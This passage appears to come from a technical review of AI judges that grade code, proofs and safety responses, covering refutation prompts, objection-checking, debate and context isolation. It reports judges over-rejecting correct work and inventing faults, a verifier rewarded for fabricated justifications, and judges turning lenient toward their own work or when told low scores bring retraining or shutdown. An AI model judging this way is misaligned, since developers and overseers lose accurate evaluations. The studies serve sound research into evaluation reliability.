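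Developers who refine a refutation prompt by hand can make the same mistake as the first search if they keep whichever wording catches the most known bugs. If they add a correct version of each example, as Jin and Chen did, they can also see how often each wording rejects correct code before they choose one.

Patent examination also requires a model to look for grounds to object. *PatRe* (2026) reports that models acting as examiners often invented defects in applications that deserved approval, and that they were much better at answering objections than at raising them. The paper did not compare the examiner role with a more neutral prompt, so the role may not have caused the excessive rejections. Patent law is difficult, and the models may have misjudged whether applications met its requirements.

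Some apparent false rejections are correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed proofs that human annotators had marked correct but a deliberately strict procedure had rejected. When the judge was GPT-5-mini or a stronger model, it had found a critical error that the annotators had missed in most of these proofs. Many smaller models raised large numbers of unfounded objections. A strong judge under a refutation prompt may look worse than it is if nobody rechecks the proofs it rejects. However, rechecking only those proofs would favour the strict judge, because the annotators may also have been wrong about proofs it accepted.

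The evidence so far comes from judges that raise an objection and decide on it in the same answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes separating these jobs when AI judges score code. An "examiner" first records facts about the code, an "advocate" argues for the highest score that the record supports, and a "challenger" argues the opposite. Like a devil's advocate in a management group, the challenger raises objections but doesn't decide what follows from them. A final judge compares both arguments with the record and is supposed to set aside challenges that are only speculation. This would let a developer ask for forceful criticism without asking for a rejection, if the final judge can tell sound objections from invented ones.

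## Checking the objections a refuting judge raises

A judge told to find a fault in a correct median function may well produce one, such as a crash on an empty list. An unfounded objection does harm only if it decides the verdict, so a developer can test each objection before counting it. The developer can do this by running the code, asking another model whether the objection holds, or having a judge weigh it against a defence of the work.

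Checking a judge's objections can only overturn rejections. It reduces false rejections, but it increases false acceptances whenever it dismisses a valid objection. Whether it improves discriminability depends on how much more often it upholds valid objections than unfounded ones.

The earlier judge that traces code badly rejects 80% of faulty functions and 60% of correct ones (a d' of about 0.6). If a check upholds 95% of the real counterexamples and 10% of the false ones, the judge and the check together reject 76% of the faulty functions and 6% of the correct ones, and d' rises to about 2.3. A check that upheld half of each at random would lower d' to about 0.3.

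### Running the code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, where judges rejected so many correct programs, Jin and Chen also built a filter that checks rejections by running the judge's proposed fix and the original program on the same tests. If the program is faulty, a good fix should pass tests that the original fails. If the judge has invented the fault, the fix will probably change nothing important or break something that worked.

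The filter applies only when a judge has rejected a program and supplied a fix. It runs both the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original program | Judge's fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix broke a working program |
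| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The judge tries again, up to twice, and the rejection stands if nothing is resolved |

If a judge rejected the correct median function and added a line to handle empty lists, both versions would give the same results on every list that the description allows, so the filter would accept the original. If the judge rejected the faulty function, a good fix would return 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but the original returns 3, so the rejection would stand.

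Jin and Chen tried the filter on all five of their judges, using the prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix. These are the averages.

| Benchmark | False rejections before | False rejections after | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

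False rejections fell by more than half on every benchmark, while false acceptances barely rose. The change was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP, where false rejections fell from 90.8% to 23.6% and false acceptances rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%, so d' rose from about 0.8 to 2.8.

The improvement came from the tests, not from Llama getting better at reading code. They had a large advantage because the benchmark's tests are meant to tell correct programs from buggy ones. A developer with tests that good could run them on the original program and skip the judge. The filter would be more useful where such tests are missing, but then it would have to rely on tests written by a model, and Jin and Chen report results only for the two kinds of tests combined.

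Weak tests can also make the filter overturn a correct rejection. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, four of the five judges accepted one more buggy program out of 40 with the filter. The rule for failed fixes adds to this risk, because a judge can find a real bug and then fail to fix it. If the tests also miss the bug, the filter will accept the program.

### Reviewers told to disprove a bug report

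Agarwal's pipeline for finding security bugs also tests claims by running software, but the claims it tests are bug reports. A reviewer who refutes one argues that the software is fine, and a false rejection discards a report of a real bug.

In the pipeline's final form, one agent argues for each report and two others, which see only the claim itself, try to disprove it. Surviving reports go to a larger panel of two advocates and three attackers. Those that remain go through a test on the software itself and then a critique by a model from a different family. The first round removed about 63% of the reports, and the larger panel removed about 42% of the rest. The model from a different family removed only about five reports, but all of them had survived the earlier rounds.

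In total, the pipeline removed about 135 of roughly 171 reports, or 79%. Agarwal assigned these removals to stages afterwards, because the procedure kept changing during the 31-day project. The settled version, used on two software libraries, removed 25 of 30 reports.

The test on real software became compulsory after ten agents unanimously but wrongly confirmed a report of a "padding oracle" in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This flaw would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to altered copies. The agents had all assumed that OpenSSL recovers the real key whenever an altered copy has valid padding. It actually recovers a wrong key, and the attempt then fails in the same way as one with invalid padding. Another agent, starting afresh, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key gave identical results, so an attacker would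 have had nothing to observe.

The dozens of agents that endorsed the report included reviewers told to disprove it. Telling them to refute it was evidently not enough when all the agents shared the same mistaken assumption.

Reviewers in another project made the opposite mistake. They unanimously rejected a report of an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because the smallest file that would trigger it seemed to be 174 megabytes, too large for an attacker to plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them. An agent assigned instead to search for other ways to trigger the overflow then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that did so. The flaw now has an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

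Tests can also mislead. An agent's test program was supposed to detect a leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, but it measured its own calculation instead. The result seemed to confirm the report until someone noticed the mistake.

Agarwal did not measure recall, the share of real bugs that survived the review, so we can't judge how good the pipeline is from the 79% figure. If even a tenth of the 135 discarded reports were correct, the pipeline threw away about 14 real bugs while keeping 36 reports. The lcms2 case shows that it could lose a real bug, but not how often it did. Agarwal also did not test the instruction to refute separately from the rest of the pipeline.

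### Asking another model

Developers cannot run a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, so they need some other way to check an objection to it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to find faults in proofs and another to check the faults the first reported.

The fault-finding model, or verifier, writes an analysis of a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, its reward in training depended mainly on how close this score came to an expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it invented the fault that supposedly justified it.

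To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, and used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier". The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing a fault lowered the verifier's reward even when its score was right.

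After this training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it. Part of the rise may therefore come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are correct. Ratings from the mathematicians would have been better evidence. The unchanged accuracy also means the extra training improved the verifier's reasons without improving its verdicts.

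Shao and colleagues later used the same kind of check to label new proofs without experts. The verifier analyses each proof several times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times, and the analysis counts only if a majority of the checks confirm it. A proof gets a low score if enough confirmed analyses support that score, and full marks if no analysis finds a genuine fault. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

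The method depends on checking a reported fault being easier than finding one. If so, a developer can have the judge search each proof many times without rejecting most of the correct ones. Suppose a single attempt finds a subtle flaw 30% of the time and invents a flaw in a correct proof 10% of the time. If a single objection across eight attempts is enough for rejection, the judge rejects 94% of the flawed proofs but also 57% of the correct ones. If a check then upholds 90% of the real objections and 10% of the invented ones, the judge still rejects 92% of the flawed proofs but only 8% of the correct ones.

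These invented figures are based on the assumption that errors in the attempts and the checks are independent. Models often make the same mistakes, as the agents did with OpenSSL, so the real benefit would be smaller.

### Objections that are true but trivial

A checker needs to recognise the kinds of unfounded objection that judges raise. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics and had experts mark the errors. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about a missing routine step, an equivalent convention or a harmless flaw in presentation. In one example, a judge rejects a sound argument about stability for using a standard approximation without deriving it.

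A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs. It was too strict in 12 cases, and in the other five it accepted only one reading of a definition or convention when another was equally valid. For example, a judge applying a definition that uses open intervals might reject a proof that builds the same family of sets from closed intervals.

The smaller model accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs, against 78.9% for GPT-5.5, but it also accepted 61.3% of the invalid ones, against 26.7%. The two models were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones (both have a d' of about 1.4), so they differed almost entirely in strictness. Some of the strictness may have come from the prompt, which told the judges to be conservative about steps that were plausible but not fully justified.

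Objections like GPT-5.5's are harder to dismiss than most of the false objections to code in Jin and Chen's experiment. Running a program will show whether it returns the wrong output, as a judge claims. But when a judge objects that a proof leaves out a step, the step may really be missing. A checker should then decide whether the omission matters, but one that only confirms the omission will uphold the objection. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier helps here because it also considers whether a fault justifies the score.

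Koren (2026) reports a similar experience in *Theorist Toolbox*, where Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. Codex flagged standard conventions as errors and demanded needless generality, but it also found three false claims. Its valid objections included a counterexample or identified a specific step that did not follow. Koren therefore recommends that a person check the algebra behind every objection. The advice is sensible but comes from a single project whose mathematics Koren describes as unverified.

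When a judge rejects bad work for a bad reason, a good checker will throw out the objection, and the bad work will pass. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen fairly often. GPT-5.5 scored 73.3 out of 100 on invalid proofs when they counted only the verdict. The score fell to 55.1 when they also compared its reasons with the experts' notes and gave half credit for a correct rejection with poorly matching reasons. Its correct rejections therefore earned about three-quarters of full credit on average.

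Another model, gpt-oss-120b, made these comparisons and agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. But it had the experts' notes to work from, which a checker in ordinary use would not have, so such a checker would probably be less reliable.

One way to avoid the side effect is to train the judge to give better reasons. Kong and colleagues trained one version of a verifier by rewarding only correct verdicts, and another by rewarding good reasons as well. On 94 proofs not used in training, the second version rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs and the first rejected 67.3%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. This looks like a gain in skill, though with so few proofs it could easily be due to chance. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, accuracy didn't change.

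### Weighing criticism against a defence

A developer can show a judge the objections and a defence of the work instead of checking each objection individually. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic running on the same model assessed the answer. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers after hearing only the proposer's case, an arrangement called "consultancy".

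The critic was free to agree with the answer, so its disagreement carried information, as a sincere dissenter's does.

The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known ways of checking the answer. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and the share of its rejections that are right. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for correct answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are correct.

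The last two columns of the table come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They show how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 with a critic (95% interval) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
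| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic therefore made these judges more discerning, not just stricter. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it tended to reject too many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate for correct answers by 33 percentage points. A critic that always had to object would be very unlikely to have this effect.

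Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and the judge must verify the criticism instead of treating it as testimony. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own when a critic was present. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't show how much each matters, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

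In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the experiment, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind. In one problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected only sums smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, found that three nodes could not give a sum of 3 because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

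In the other case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge appeared to be checking the criticism, but running the program once with n set to zero would have shown that the critic was right.

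The defence added very little. In the pairs that benefited, the judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time when they saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. The benefit also did not come from having more text to read. Giving the Qwen3.5-35B judge two independent proposers, each defending its own answer, did not clearly improve on using one. A single independent critique takes less compute than a debate and seems to work about as well, at least for judging finished answers.

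In the successful pairs, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, so a developer who trusts the stronger model could use its verdict directly and get much the same accuracy. The judge is more useful if the stronger model might be dishonest. Research on debate is mainly about that situation, but the models in this experiment had not been trained to deceive the judge.

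The critic also helps less when the judge is strong. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from adding a critic on programming problems shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge did much better than the smaller one without a critic, and about as well with one.

Part of the original gain from adding a critic on those problems came from a sceptical prompt. It told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, to work through an example, to find a concrete failing input before calling an answer wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised the smaller judge's macro-F1 from 69.2 to 77.4 without a critic, but only from 83.3 to 84.7 with one, so the gain from the critic fell to 7.3 points. According to Elasky and colleagues, the sceptical prompt had greatly increased false rejections without a matching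 fall in false acceptances.

They also read a sample of cases in which the judge, under this prompt, had rejected a correct answer that the proposer and the critic both supported. The judge had often made up a counterexample, sometimes by getting the arithmetic wrong halfway through. Requiring a failing input was supposed to prevent unfounded rejections, but the judge could meet the requirement with an input on which the program worked. Running the program on that input would have exposed the mistake.

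## Hiding the author, the conversation and earlier verdicts from the judge

Checking a judge's objections catches mistakes after the judge has made them, whereas context isolation tries to prevent some of them by limiting what the judge sees. Suppose a coding assistant has written the faulty median function and a developer asks a model to judge it. Besides the code and its description, the judge might see six other things.

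If the judge sees the whole conversation and is the same model as the assistant, the code looks like its own earlier message, and it may carry on from there instead of checking. If it sees the author's name, it might treat the name as a sign of quality. It might also accept the assistant's reasoning ("sorting puts the median in the middle") and miss the error. It may defer to a user's remark that the function works, or take an earlier reviewer's approval as a sign that there is nothing left to find. A note about what depends on the verdict might make it reluctant to reject the code.

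Some of this information is also useful. For example, the user may have said only in the conversation that every list would have an odd number of values, in which case the function is fine.

### The same argument from a user and side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models respond differently to an argument when it comes from a user. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and gave their reasoning. Each model then saw another model's reasoned argument for a different answer, once as the user's reply in the same conversation and once in a new prompt that showed both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate. The original answer was right in about half of the cases, and the counterargument was right in the rest.

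The models adopted the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it came from the user and 43.6% when they compared the answers side by side. In the table, the counterargument is the work under judgment. The figures are averages over the eight models, so d' and c are approximate.

| How the counterargument arrived | Accepts correct ones (H) | Accepts wrong ones (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a user's reply | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
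| Side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The side-by-side format mostly made the models harder to persuade. They gave up fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and they became only a little better at telling good counterarguments from bad ones. The format still helps, on balance, when a model is usually right to begin with.

Llama 3.3 70B changed the most. It abandoned 80.3% of its right answers when a user argued against them, but 43.4% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was easier to persuade in the side-by-side comparison.

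When a user confidently stated what the answer should be, without giving an argument, the models adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up three-quarters of their right answers. A more formal message, again without an argument, persuaded them 24.1% of the time, but it also told them to consider their earlier analysis, so tone was not the only difference.

The side-by-side prompt removed the user, the conversation and any sign that one of the answers was the model's own. The experiment therefore supports starting afresh, but it can't show which of the three changes caused the effect.

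### Work that the judge wrote itself

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the third of those changes. Models wrote software patches and rated them for correctness from 0 to 10. A model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

In a new conversation, a working patch received a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next reply and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, d' fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. The models became both more lenient and worse at telling the patches apart, because they raised their ratings more for failing patches than for working ones. The patch judges Li tested had a d' of only about 1, so the patches in this study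 were probably easier to tell apart than Li's.

In a related test, comments hidden in the code had tricked the model into writing an insecure patch. In one version, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

The bias was weak or absent when another model or a person had actually written the patch. A developer who tests self-review on a stored set of other people's code will therefore see little of the bias, and may trust self-review too much.

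Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such labels changed judges' scores. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections once Chae and colleagues had controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With labels, the same selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another language model's. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised ratings and the "another" label lowered them.

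The tasks may explain the disagreement. Code either works or doesn't, but a story selection has no right answer, so a label is one of the few things a judge can go on. Names can also matter on their own. In a preliminary run for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge gave documents slightly lower scores when the filename credited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

A developer with a lenient judge could try to exploit this by labelling all work as another model's. Like a sceptical tone, though, the label would most likely only raise the judge's threshold for approval.

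### Errors that a fresh look can and cannot reveal

A model may miss an error in its own work but catch the same error in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answer either in a model's own reply or in the user's message, then checked whether the model went on to reach the right one. Fourteen open models corrected the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that corrects 80% of a user's errors would correct only about 28% of its own.

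Tsui calls this the "self-correction blind spot". Tsui let the models continue writing after the error and measured whether they corrected it without being asked to check, so the blind spot differs from poor reviewing. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, so a new conversation isn't the only remedy. The 14 models were also of an older kind that doesn't reason at length before answering.

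Most of the errors in that test came from the experimenter or from other models. Tsui also collected errors the models had made themselves and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's makes the model somewhat more likely to correct it, but the model will probably still miss most of its own errors.

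### Starting a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the common advice to paste finished work into a new session and ask for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then had five errors planted in each, such as making a date calculator count Saturday as a business day. The same model reviewed each piece three times in each of four ways.

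| Type of review | Planted errors found | Objections that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the first two columns. The review in a new session scored clearly higher than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004), but its advantage over a single review in the old session was small and not significant (p = 0.26).

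The first version of Song's paper made a stronger claim based on only the first run, in which the new session scored 37.2% and the old one 25.7%. In the second run, the old session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later found that 92% of the objections recorded for the old session's third run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run because the objections might not have been real model output. The new session's lead would have been statistically significant (p = 0.043) if that run had been included.

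Song's follow-up paper, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), still makes the stronger claim. It treats the benefit of separate sessions as established and gives the scores as 28.6% and 24.6%, with a p-value of 0.008. The scores are averages over three runs, but the p-value comes from the first run alone.

Even the comparison with a second review is confounded. The reviews in the old session were in Korean and many in the new one were in English, which may have affected both the reviewing and the automatic scoring. The second review may also have scored lower because of its prompt. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later study that reuses these reviews, reports that the prompt asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which would steer it away from errors it had already found.

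Reviewing in a new session produced fewer objections that matched no planted error, about 3.1 per piece against 4.2 for the first review in the old session, while finding about as many planted errors. This may reflect better judgment rather than greater strictness. But every piece contained errors and the reviewers gave no overall verdict, so the experiment can't show how often either kind of review would reject correct work. Some of the unmatched objections may also have identified real faults that Claude had introduced.

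### Bringing in a second model

A new session hides the conversation, but the same model still has whatever gaps in knowledge led to the error. Song's later study therefore gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without the original request. The study covered 900 sessions, including the earlier reviews by Claude.

No single reviewer was significantly better than Claude in a new session. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an F1 of 32.3% against Claude's 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% when it had the request. Pairs of reviewers differed more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

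The mixed pair may have found more errors because different models notice different things, or because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, and Song can't separate the two explanations. On the 29 pieces with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, which is not a significant difference. The 56.7% also comes from Claude's best run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

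Counting only the errors found favours any method that raises more objections. A second model also adds mistaken objections, and in this study it sometimes reported that a feature did not exist when it was merely unfamiliar. Song also reanalysed public data in which models had checked other models' answers. Reviews by two different models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by one model. Wherever mixing models raised the share of errors found, it also raised the share of correct answers rejected, which looks like the effect of a lower threshold for rejecting answers. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how many more errors a second model can find.

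### Earlier verdicts

There is less evidence about showing a judge what earlier judges decided. In Song's experiment, the second review had access to the first and did worse, but it also had a different prompt. Song mentions a pilot in which a verifier and then a director could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Song also cites an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) on debates between models, in which removing the labels showing who gave each answer nearly eliminated one model's bias towards its peers' answers over its own.

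Hiding earlier verdicts is sensible anyway if the developer wants to count votes, because a second judge that copies the first adds no new information. But hiding them doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are independent. Agarwal's pipeline isolated some of its reviewers, and the agents still shared a mistaken assumption about OpenSSL.

A specific objection is different from a verdict. The stronger judges that Elasky and colleagues tested made better decisions when they could read a critic's case, because they checked it. A developer could get the benefits of both independence and criticism by asking the judge for its own verdict before showing it other reviewers' objections.

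### What depends on the verdict

A judge's prompt may also include the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe or unsafe. Each model judged every response under four prompts, for 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each added one consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

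All three judges became more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the judge and the consequence. The paper's detailed results for the same two safety benchmarks give smaller average drops, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. The largest drop was for subtly harmful responses. DeepSeek-R1-32B labeled 33.1% of these unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users, which should have made its verdicts stricter.

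The judges also rejected fewer good responses. When the prompt mentioned retraining, Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate on one benchmark fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for subtly harmful responses and from 10.0% to 7.3% for clearly safe ones. Its d' stayed at about 1.0, so only its threshold for rejecting a response changed. The other two judges changed in much the same way under that prompt.

The added text also described the task as part of a safety programme or audit, and no control added irrelevant text of the same length. The wording may therefore matter as much as the stakes. Raising the stakes had little effect when Shahriar and colleagues warned their judges about security breaches.

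Reading the judge's reasoning may not reveal the influence. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1-32B's explanations for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. But the search may have missed something, because its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it is surprising that none of them appeared in so much writing about harmful content.

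Since a statement of the stakes tells the judge nothing about the work, a developer loses nothing by leaving it out.

### What a judge needs to see

If isolation hides what the user asked for, the judge can't tell a fault from a deliberate choice, and if it hides the evidence, the judge can't tell whether a claim is true. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of missing information by giving the same judges the same work with and without the material that the work was supposed to follow.

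In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant found three passages in a search and replied that they did not give enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

A better judge did not make up for missing evidence. On 1,100 claims from a fact-checking benchmark, three judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Guessing would score 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

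Missing evidence can also make a judge too strict. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for false sentences in news summaries and varied what else it could read.

| What the judge saw | Accepts correct sentences (H) | Accepts false sentences (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary only | 20% | 7% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The summary and the article | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| The summary, the article and a reference summary | 30% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

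Giving the judge the article made it more skilled and less strict. Adding a correct human-written summary as a reference then undid much of the improvement. Good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the judge seems to have rejected sentences because the reference left those facts out. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. A language model decided whether the judge's complaints matched the known errors in the summaries. A second model was stricter about this, so the percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

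In a test on answers drawn from retrieved passages, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but raised slightly more false objections. Giving the judge an unrelated document of the same length was worse than giving it none, and increased the number of false objections per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Stating the requirements explicitly reduced false objections the most, but did not help the judge find more errors.

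The harm grows when another model acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues used instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. The models' first responses met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them to satisfy a judge that had seen only the responses, the responses met 70%. When the models were told only to revise, with no feedback, the responses met 87%. The judge's complaints had led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and to violate 331 they had met.

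That judge had less information than most judges in ordinary use. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge received the user's request but not the specific requirements, as might happen if a developer had put them in a system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

This seems to conflict with Song's results, in which reviewers that saw the original request did no better and perhaps worse. The difference is probably due to the kinds of errors involved. A reviewer can tell that Saturday is not a business day without seeing the user's request, but it needs the request to know about a word limit. Across 49 types of error, Kumar and colleagues also found that the source helped most when the evidence of an error was outside the work, and could hurt when all the evidence was in the work.

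### What to withhold and what to supply

The useful distinction is between information relevant to whether the work is right and information about what someone thinks of the work or wants the verdict to be.

| Information | Show it to the judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's requirements, including exceptions | Yes | Without them, a deliberate choice can look like a fault |
| Source material | Yes, at least the relevant passages | Some errors are invisible without it |
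| Actual test results | Yes | They are evidence, unlike the author's claim that the tests passed |
| A reference answer | Only if there is one right answer | Otherwise the judge may reject acceptable alternatives |
| The author's reasoning | Only if it is part of the work, as in a proof | It can make a wrong answer look plausible |
| Other reviewers' objections | After the judge's own first verdict | The judge can check them, but may copy them if it sees them first |
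| Earlier verdicts | No | They make the judges less independent |
| The conversation and the author's name | No | They can make a judge more lenient, especially towards its own work |
| A user's opinion of the work | No | The judge may defer to it |
| The consequences of the verdict | No | They can shift the threshold and say nothing about the work |

The hardest part is extracting the user's requirements from the conversation before hiding the rest. If the assistant that wrote the work also summarises what the user wanted, it may present its own decisions as the user's. Copying the user's words is safer. For example, the judge should accept the median function if the user wrote that every list has an odd number of values, but if only the assistant said so, the judge should treat it as an assumption to check.

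## Rejecting when the judge is unsure

A judge with all the available information may still be unable to reach a verdict. Suppose the user never said whether the median function will receive lists with an even number of values. The judge can see that the function fails on such lists but can't tell whether the failure matters.

Developers can handle cases like this with four rules that are easy to confuse.

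| Rule | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt counts as rejection | The judge can't tell whether even-length lists will occur | Reject |
| Missing evidence or output counts as rejection | The tests did not run, or the judge's reply was unreadable | Reject |
| One objection vetoes | Two judges accept the function and a third objects | Reject |
| Doubt goes to someone else | The judge can't tell whether even-length lists will occur | A person or a stronger judge decides |

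Fail-on-uncertainty covers the top two rows. A veto is different because it can apply even when all three judges are confident of their verdicts. Escalation is the only rule that leaves the case undecided.

### Unresolved work

A judge may reject work because it found a fault, or because it lacked a good enough reason to accept. With only two verdicts, the developer can't tell which happened. A third verdict, "unresolved", separates doubt from faults and can record what is missing. The developer then knows whether to look for a bug or ask the user about an unclear requirement. During training, giving doubtful work the same low reward as faulty work may teach a model to avoid correct solutions that its judge finds hard to follow.

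A judge's doubt can be weaker evidence against the work than it seems. Suppose a judge with a d' of 1.90 assesses 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them wrong. It accepts work that seems clearly good, rejects work that seems clearly bad and marks the rest unresolved. The bell-curve model gives these results with cut-offs 0.70 above and below the midpoint.

| Verdict | Correct work | Wrong work |
|---|---|---|
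| Accept | 540 | 5 |
| Unresolved | 315 | 35 |
| Reject | 45 | 60 |

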